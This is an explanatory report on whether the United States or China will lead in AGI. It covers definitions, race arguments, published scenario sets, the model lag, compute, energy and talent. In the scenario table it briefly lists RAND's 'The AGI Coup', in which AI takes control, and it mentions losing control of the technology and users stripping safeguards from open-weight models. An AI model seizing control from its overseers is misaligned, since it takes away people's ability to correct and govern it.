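# Who Will Lead in AGI, the United States or China, and What Each Outcome Would Mean for Global Power

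## What does it mean to lead in AGI?

The United States and China are the two countries with the companies, chips and money to compete for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In late 2026 the United States is ahead in both models and chips. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gives the usual Western estimate of the gap between the two countries' leading models as around six months, and adds that China has advantages elsewhere. The governments also talk while they compete. In September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Companies in both countries name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as their goal, and much of the argument about who will lead is about what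 that term means.

### AGI and superintelligence

AGI is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses similar wording. This definition leaves open which tasks count and whose performance sets the standard. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns something nobody taught it. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists human mental abilities that a system would have to match. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, avoids the term and speaks of "powerful AI". *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares these last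 four views and points out that all of them come from people who are building the technology they define.

Who reaches AGI first depends on how it is defined. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Yet within the same ten days, Huxiu recounts, OpenAI's chief executive said the company was not quite there, and its chief research officer put it 80% of the way. By OpenAI's own standard, then, the United States reaches AGI first, at about this time. But Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports the view of Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in a 2023 piece with Peter Norvig that the language models of that time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On that view, American companies reached AGI at least three years ago,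 and the balance of power hardly changed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a stricter test, which requires the full cognitive range of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57%, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories, so by that test nobody had yet reached AGI.

The Chinese scientists Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, hold that true AGI must also have a body and be able to act in the physical world, a requirement Astra cannot meet. If they are right, robots matter as much as data centres, and it is very unclear who is first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reports their view, adds that the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad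 usefulness more than crossing a threshold.

An official announcement of AGI can't be relied on to settle who won. For some years, such an announcement would have had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that the two companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates in April 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman's answer at a September briefing, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

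Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. It differs from AGI in level of ability as well as breadth. These can vary separately, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general, so government statements that use the term may refer to ordinary software.

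### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Analysts measure compute by total processing capacity. Training and running models both use chips, so a country short of chips has to choose between building its next model and serving customers of its current one.

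That is why Washington has concentrated on chips. In October 2022 it imposed sweeping export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, in this case chiefly to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, explains that US law covered the sale of a chip but not remote access to one, so a Chinese company could train its models on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access, according to a notice from CNAS.

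Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce part of its ability. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Distillation appeals to fast followers, countries or companies that let others make breakthroughs and copy them quickly, because it saves much of the cost of discovery. The usual measure of how well they follow is the lag, the time one country's best models take to match a level the other country's best models have already reached.

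An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese laboratories have often released their models this way, which helps the models spread and also lets users remove the safeguards. Anthropic thinks the Chinese companies have recently begun to withhold their best models.

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another. China, for example, has abundant, cheap energy but too few advanced chips. Adoption is how widely and deeply an economy, a government or an army uses AI, as distinct from how good the best model is.

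### Four fronts

Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries integrate AI most effectively across business and the public sector.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the AI stack on which the world economy runs.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

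The list is useful, though there is some reason to distrust its source. Anthropic sells frontier models, and its paper urges the US government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips. The paper ranks intelligence first, on the grounds that better models drive both military change and sales. It says very little about resilience except that it is important.

A country can lead in one area of AI and trail in another, and Anthropic's argument depends on this. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but China puts AI to work faster at home and sells cheap, "good enough" systems abroad. The balance of power moves towards China even though the best model is still American. This split is already partly visible. In July 2026, with its models about six months behind, China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global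 South, as Asia Times reported. These partnerships promise distribution but don't show that anyone in those countries is using Chinese AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues more broadly that Chinese developers are advancing in areas other than the one that gets the most attention in the United States.

People's views on export controls tend to depend on which front they care about most. For those who put intelligence first, every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory is a loss. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning differently: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." By that definition, a Chinese company running its systems on American chips can count as a small American success, and Sacks argued that this was better than pushing China to build its own chips. Nvidia and Anthropic each hold a view of winning that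 suits their own product. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees with Sacks, and Anthropic, which sells the models, does not.

### Is it a race?

Some writers believe the race to AGI has a finishing line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the best available system sets the speed of progress, so whoever has it improves fastest and any gap keeps growing. The leader would then turn the same research capacity to weapons, including cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and defences that could stop its missiles. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, which it could use to shut down every other AI programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI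 researcher and probably the best-known exponent of this view, wrote that "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The argument depends on at least two assumptions. Progress must feed on itself strongly enough that a follower can't catch up by copying, buying or stealing, and the leader must keep control of what it has built. The threshold it relies on is superintelligence, or the automation of AI research, rather than AGI under the looser definitions, so the fact that no one gained control of the world after Brockman's announcement is not evidence against it.

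Others do not expect the contest to end. CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS describes phases in which one country is close to AGI, then one has it, then both do, but warns that these could blur together if AGI's arrival is not a discrete event and outsiders cannot observe it. A panel convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

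Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In its paper, the company objects to the word "race" because it "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". But it also urges the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, describes an advantage in compute that compounds into "a durable lead in AI itself", and presents a favourable scenario in which the American lead is still growing in 2028. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since a lead can grow without becoming final. But a steadily growing lead gives policymakers most of the same reasons to hurry as a finish line would. In practice, the two views differ on whether a follower can still catch up once AI does much of the research, which is an empirical question.

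### Who benefits from the word

Some critics say that American companies promoted the idea of a race because it benefited them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, makes the fullest case for this. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators in 2018 that if they restricted facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission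 to the government on AI policy. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington know they can get almost any proposal through by tying it to China.

Transformer also discloses an interest, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think-tank work behind the export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which fear of the other side's decisive advantage produces the behaviour each side fears. It notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

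The counterargument is that both governments act as rivals whatever the companies say. In 2017, before most of the lobbying that Transformer describes, China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Washington restricts chip exports, and Beijing has answered with bans on exports of critical minerals. Chinese state media also write of a global AI race. According to Asia Times, they claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

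A model from RAND, an American research institute, generalises the reply. In it, states weigh the perceived benefit of being first against risks such as losing control of the technology. Its results suggest that states have an incentive to speed up until they have some means of coordinating. But because the model uses perceived benefit, it still predicts a race if companies have persuaded leaders to overrate the prize, so it does not answer the critics' charge.

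The rivalry over AI is real, and American lobbying did not create it. The companies lobby in opposite directions, with Anthropic citing China to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia citing it to argue for looser ones. There is less evidence for the narrower claim that both governments are racing to be first to AGI, since China's 2017 goal was to lead in AI, which is different from reaching AGI first. The critics' case is strongest against this winner-takes-all version of the rivalry.

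### Three outcomes

None of the outcomes compared in the following sections requires a finishing line:

- **Continued US dominance** is the outcome in which US firms stay far enough ahead in models, compute and foreign sales that no rival can offer an equal.
- **Chinese leadership** is the outcome in which China is ahead, either in the best models (the frontier route) or in use at home and abroad (the adoption route).
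- **A multipolar field** is the outcome in which no country has a usable lead; it includes US–China parity, several strong countries, and wide spread to many actors.

The "several strong countries" would be middle powers, meaning countries or blocs other than the United States and China with some strength in AI, such as the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states.

The first outcome has stricter requirements than the second, because American firms have to hold three leads at once, whereas China needs only one of its two routes. If the best models are still American in 2030 but China is ahead in using AI, both in its own economy and in other countries, then China leads by the adoption route, even though American models would still rank first on test scores. The hardest cases to classify lie between the first outcome and the third, and they depend on what counts as a "usable" lead.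 A six-month lag matters a great deal if the leader can use that time to do something the follower cannot later undo. Otherwise, it is compatible with a multipolar field.

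## What outcomes have analysts proposed?

Between July 2025 and May 2026, a think tank, a former US national security adviser with a co-author, and two AI companies published four sets of scenarios, 22 in all, for how the contest between the United States and China might turn out. A scenario describes one possible future and, unlike a forecast, need not come with a probability. Planners use scenarios to find out what their plans depend on. CNAS wrote in August 2026 that AGI's effect on US–China competition had received comparatively little rigorous attention, and these four sets rest largely on their authors' judgement about which few variables matter.

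### How many countries build it

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight scenarios that combine two variables. The first is whether several actors develop AGI in a tight race or a single actor leads. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The report includes a short story for each scenario and a discussion of the assumptions that would have to hold for it to come true.

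Pavel and colleagues chose the number of developers partly because US policy can change it. If AGI requires enormous amounts of compute, few can build it, and export controls on chips make that group smaller. If a technical breakthrough makes training cheap, or someone steals or publishes the trained models, many actors will have AGI. They acknowledge that the two variables aren't independent, because cheaper training would also make it harder for the United States to dominate.

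The RAND team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and then revised the drafts. The interviewees never saw the final eight scenarios. They responded to an earlier set about whether governments succeed or fail in controlling AGI, and the team kept only one of its titles, "The Corked Bottle". The interviews are therefore better evidence for the choice of variables than for the final scenarios. The team also warns that because most of the interviewees were AI specialists, the scenarios may lean towards technical factors.

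Pavel and colleagues classify "Cold War 2", in which the United States and China end up with roughly equivalent AGI, as an outcome that strengthens America's adversaries. They compare each country's power with what it had before AGI, and parity would end the United States' present lead. The outcome is multipolar if judged by where the two countries end up. The team also considered an outcome in which both countries gain on the rest of the world, which is arguably the most important one for everyone else, but merged it with the others because they judged that such gains usually favour one side.

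### Whether rivals can catch up

Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Foreign Affairs*, ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

- **Is superintelligence reachable?** Either AI gets there and can go on improving itself, or progress stalls for an extended period, with systems that are superb at some tasks and poor at others.
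- **Is catching up easy?** Either rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly through spying, leaked models or distillation, or it depends on hardware, data and expertise that are much harder to reproduce.
- **Is China racing?** Either Beijing is spending heavily to reach the frontier, or it is concentrating on putting AI to use and copying American advances when they appear.

The combinations give eight numbered worlds, and a policy that is right in one can be wrong in another. In World One, superintelligence is reachable, catching up is hard and China is racing, so Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as they can be enforced. In World Seven, China is also racing, but superintelligence is out of reach and copying is easy, so they think controls would achieve less and might backfire in extreme cases. Two officials who disagree about chip sales may therefore disagree about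 China only on how fast it can copy.

Sullivan and Feldman advise the US government to pick the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worlds in which the country is most exposed. The answers to their three questions affect one another, which complicates this. US export controls help determine how hard it is to catch up, and China's decision to race depends on how it sees the other two questions. World Two, in which the United States pursues superintelligence without a serious rival, looks especially unstable. Sullivan and Feldman concede that if the United States got there, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight".

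The framework is meant to help only one side, the United States, plan for each world, and it defines success as American security, prosperity and democratic values. Sullivan also has a stake in defending the October 2022 chip controls, which the United States imposed while he was in office. That is less of a problem because the framework includes worlds in which those controls would do little good.

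### Better models or wider use

OpenAI's scenarios extend only two years ahead. *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, which Brannen wrote for the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, sets out four futures based on compute and adoption. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, the original diagram plots US computing capacity relative to China's on one axis and how widely American AI spreads on the other. The United States wins both futures in which its AI spreads widely, and China wins the other two, so adoption decides the winner and compute affects only how that country wins.

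In "The US Standard", for example, American companies win customers abroad through trust, innovation and alliances even though data-centre construction slows at home. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but a growing number of countries choose China for its prices, customised models and ability to deploy at scale. Brannen does not rank the two countries' models in that scenario, so China could come out ahead even if its best models were still behind America's.

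Anthropic considers model intelligence most important but accepts that wider use could outweigh it, so its disagreement with OpenAI is mostly about how closely leads in chips, models and customers are linked. Anthropic expects better chips to bring better models, and better models to bring customers. If so, controls on chips also protect American sales abroad. In OpenAI's scheme, the United States could keep its lead in chips and still lose most of its foreign customers.

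Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in what the US government does. In the first, the government tightens chip controls, curbs distillation and speeds up AI adoption, and the United States gains the long lead that Anthropic wants. In the second, it leaves loopholes open or loosens the controls, and China nearly catches up. Neither scenario covers the possibility that China catches up despite tighter controls, or falls behind for other reasons when the government does nothing, so the two illustrate Anthropic's existing argument without testing it.

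The second scenario is also milder than its introduction suggests. Anthropic warns there of Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself their models are "only a few months behind". That is close to the gap of "at least several months" that Anthropic estimated when it published the paper. Most of the harm in the scenario comes from China's wider use of AI, which is odd given that Anthropic ranks intelligence first.

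OpenAI has a stake in its scenarios too. In *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), it argued that the United States needs far more electricity to keep its lead in AI, and its most favourable scenario, "America's AI Century", begins with the country solving its infrastructure bottlenecks. In both companies' best outcomes for the United States, the government has helped with what the company was lobbying for. The companies may still be right, but neither set of scenarios is independent evidence for the policy its author wants.

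### Sets from other countries

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, leaves out any response by UK ministers so that the scenarios favour no government policy and departments can test different responses against the same future. The original 2023 exercise drew on more than 70 experts. The team gave each of five major uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, officials rewrote the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

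The five British scenarios differ first in how fast AI improves. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates sharply in "Take-Off". The six uncertainties behind the scenarios do not include which country leads. The Government Office for Science expects global competition to continue, with the United States and China leading separate spheres of influence, and is more concerned with what happens to a country that is not at the frontier of AI. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces many workers while most of the profits go overseas, a problem Britain could face whichever superpower was ahead.

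In several of these scenarios, unlike RAND's, technical limits could keep AI from becoming AGI. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so in their scenarios only a deliberate halt, an accident or a war can stop it. In one of the futures in *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work. Half of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds allow for something similar. A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends preparing for the full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, and lists among the dangers the decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly.

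Comparable Chinese sets of outcomes are hard to find. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues for a single outcome. The trap is the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. Cai accepts that AI sharpens the rivalry over technology and standards, but predicts "symbiotic competition", in which linked supply chains, shared dangers and contacts between technical communities restrain both countries. Cai argues that China should use this period to build its own technology and accumulate a lasting advantage. Interdependence is not a main variable in any of the American sets. Cai's thesis fits best with a multipolar field, though it is one scholar's view and weak evidence of what Beijing expects.

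### The scenarios side by side

The table sorts the scenarios by the countries' final positions, regardless of what the scenarios' authors called the outcome. The last column also includes scenarios that leave the outcome open.

| Set | US dominance | Chinese leadership | Multipolar field | None of these, or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle (slowed by treaty); The AGI Coup (AI takes control); Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |
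| Sullivan and Feldman | World Two (US alone at the frontier of superintelligence); World Six (comfortable US lead) | – | World Three (superintelligence spreads widely) | World One (race to superintelligence); World Four (brief US lead); World Five (long innovation race); World Seven (race to spread AI, China at the frontier); World Eight (race to spread AI, US innovating) |
| Brannen (OpenAI) | America's AI Century; The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics; China's AI+ World | – | – |
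| Anthropic | Scenario one (commanding US lead) | – | Scenario two (neck and neck) | – |
| Government Office for Science | – | – | – | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy; Take-Off |

Some of these placements are debatable. "The US Standard" falls a little short of dominance because the United States is no longer pulling ahead in compute. In RAND's coalition of democracies, the gap between the United States and its rivals widens, but the scenario could also count as multipolar because several countries develop AGI. Anthropic's second scenario is in the multipolar column because China has only part of foreign markets, but its share is growing fast, which moves the scenario towards Chinese leadership through adoption. Five of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds count as undecided because they describe the conditions of the contest but not its result. In World One, for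 example, either country could reach superintelligence first, or both could.

Of the 22 American scenarios, seven end in US dominance, four in a multipolar field and three in Chinese leadership. These counts don't measure likelihood, because Pavel and colleagues deliberately looked for the futures with the largest consequences, including unlikely ones. Neither the four American sets nor the British scenarios give probabilities. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did aim for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, which tells one detailed story with two endings. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

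The Chinese leadership column has few scenarios, and most of them depend on AI adoption. "Authoritarian Advantage" rests on China's lead in commercialising AI and building it into society, and "China's AI+ World" rests on cost and scale. Only "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" explicitly gives China the lead in models, and that scenario requires relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. Sullivan and Feldman mention Beijing reaching superintelligence first, but only as a contingency within World One. American analysts have given much more thought to China winning through adoption than to China building the best AI. That may reflect the evidence, or analysts may have overlooked the same possibility in all four sets of scenarios.

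## Who is ahead now, and by how much?

The United States has had the world's most capable AI model at every point since 2023, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In late October 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It is harder to say how far behind the Chinese models are, and this year's estimates range from about six weeks to about nine months.

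### The lag in months

In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by testing Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. That is a lag of about six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February, a lag of about four months. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that began in April, CAISI had found a lag of about eight months.

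Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, came closer still, though how close depends on the index. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that American models had reached its level only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's index takes account of how hard each test is. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability, which seems right for a question about AGI, but concedes that the Artificial Analysis index matches users' experience well.

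All these figures measure how long ago American models first reached the level that a Chinese model has just matched. The time China will need to match today's best American model could be longer. By extending the trend on Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, in about March 2027, a lag of 11 months. Extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave a lag of just under nine months. These forecasts rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, but they show how one expert can say six months and another nine about the same situation, depending on which lag they measure.

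Estimates from this autumn are mostly higher than those from July. In September, Volz and Metz put the gap at around six months in the New York Times. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity and matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In November, the China analyst Dan Wang put the overall lead at six to nine months, without giving a method, in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's magazine Freedom Frequency. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

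Part of this rise is due to timing, because the lag is shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a new flagship and grows until the next one. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was about 155.5. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and was not in first place. Together, the estimates suggest that the lag shrank from about eight months in April to about five in July and has probably grown since. But they compare different models in different ways, so the trend is much less certain than the American lead itself.

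### How 3% can mean six months

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-owned, but the figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of an American financial data company. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June.

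These percentages compare performance, and the lag compares dates. A small difference in performance can go with a long lag, especially on tests that the best models have nearly solved. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, show how much the score gap between the same two models can vary:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
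| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

Scores on the mathematics test are capped at 100%, so it can't measure how much better the stronger model is. On PortBench, where scores are well below the maximum, GPT-5.5 scores nearly twice as high as the other model.

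CAISI measures ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half the tasks on a hard test, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91% of them. On an easier test, where the weaker model solves 95% of tasks (odds of 19 to 1), the stronger one has odds of 190 to 1 and solves 99.5%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a score gap of 41 percentage points on the hard test and 4.5 on the easy one.

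Even on an index with no maximum score, a small percentage gap can mean a lag of several months. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index since January. That gap was about 5% of a leading score of roughly 160, but it corresponded to a lag of four months.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap is therefore compatible with a lag of six months or more. Its fall from 15% earlier in the year is weak evidence that China is catching up, because scores on any fixed test converge as all models improve. But the lag in months also shrank in the first half of 2026, so China did catch up somewhat. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily's readers that the lag had fallen from two or three years before DeepSeek emerged to two or three months. scaling01 found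 a similar lag of 2.9 months by fitting trends to the Artificial Analysis index, so Zhang may be thinking of the practical tasks on which Chinese models do best.

The choice of tests also matters because developers choose which results to publish, and a selective choice can make a model look closer to the leaders than it is. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but none of the 35 covered cybersecurity. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own programming test, which Z.ai could not have trained the model on. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software vulnerabilities, 84.5% to 83.8%, but lost badly at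 exploiting them, 54.4% to 78.0%.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* adds that scores on public benchmarks directly affect Z.ai's share price. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, which raised scores on them by 5–10%.

### Unreleased models

American companies have had stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public on 9 June. scaling01 isn't certain that the February version was the finished one. If it was, comparisons of public models understated Anthropic's position by as much as three and a half months. In July, scaling01 guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training GPT-6 and Fable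 5.1. By October, both companies' new models were at or near the top of Epoch's index.

Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so it would be wrong to add the whole three and a half months to the lag. Counting unreleased models on both sides probably still widens the American lead, because American companies have more compute for training, and scaling01 thinks their more thorough safety testing could add another month between finishing a model and releasing it.

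### Compute

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity and that the gap is still widening. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives almost the same American share for that month. It estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of global AI computing power, which would be more than all of China holds.

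A rise from 5:1 to 7:1 in 18 months would be consistent with a widening gap, but Wang does not explain how he reached his figure, so the two ratios may not be comparable. Chip production is better evidence of whether the gap is widening. Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's most important AI chipmaker. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Total processing performance depends on both the number of chips and their speed. Huawei's output could grow over that period and still fall as a percentage of Nvidia's if Nvidia's grew faster.

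Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls, and the estimate helps its case. The estimate also depends on companies carrying out their plans, and it covers only one company on each side. Other Chinese firms also design AI chips, as do Google and Amazon in the United States. The American advantage is so large that including them probably wouldn't reverse it. Anthropic also cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

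Chinese companies can use more compute than Chinese factories produce. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at $10 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data that suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. By comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count of the chips in China misses.

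Both supplements came under pressure in November. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new American rule on remote access, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. TSMC and Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese companies that design their own chips but have them made abroad, including Baidu's chip business and ByteDance, according to seldon.report's *TSMC and Samsung suspend some chip shipments to Chinese customers* (2026). These suspensions should widen the compute gap, at least in the short run.

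### Energy

China has a clear lead in energy. Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and that it has 39 nuclear plants under construction while the United States has none. Capacity is what a power station could produce at full output, which solar and wind farms seldom reach, so the gap in actual electricity may be smaller than ten to one, though it would still be large.

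For an AI company, opening a data centre on time can matter more than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is large but too small to train a frontier model. Doubling the American price of electricity would cost its owner about $441 million over the centre's life, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million. The model does not cover China, but it suggests that China's main advantage in electricity is being able to connect new data centres quickly.

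China is short of advanced chips, while American companies have to queue for grid connections. The American problem seems less serious for now, since OpenAI switched on the first phase of its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

### Talent and capital

China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, while the United States attracts the most talented. Many of the researchers in American laboratories are therefore Chinese. Wang says they come for higher salaries, access to much more compute and the chance to work with other talented people. The American lead in talent therefore depends partly on people educated in China, and it would shrink if more of them stayed there or returned.

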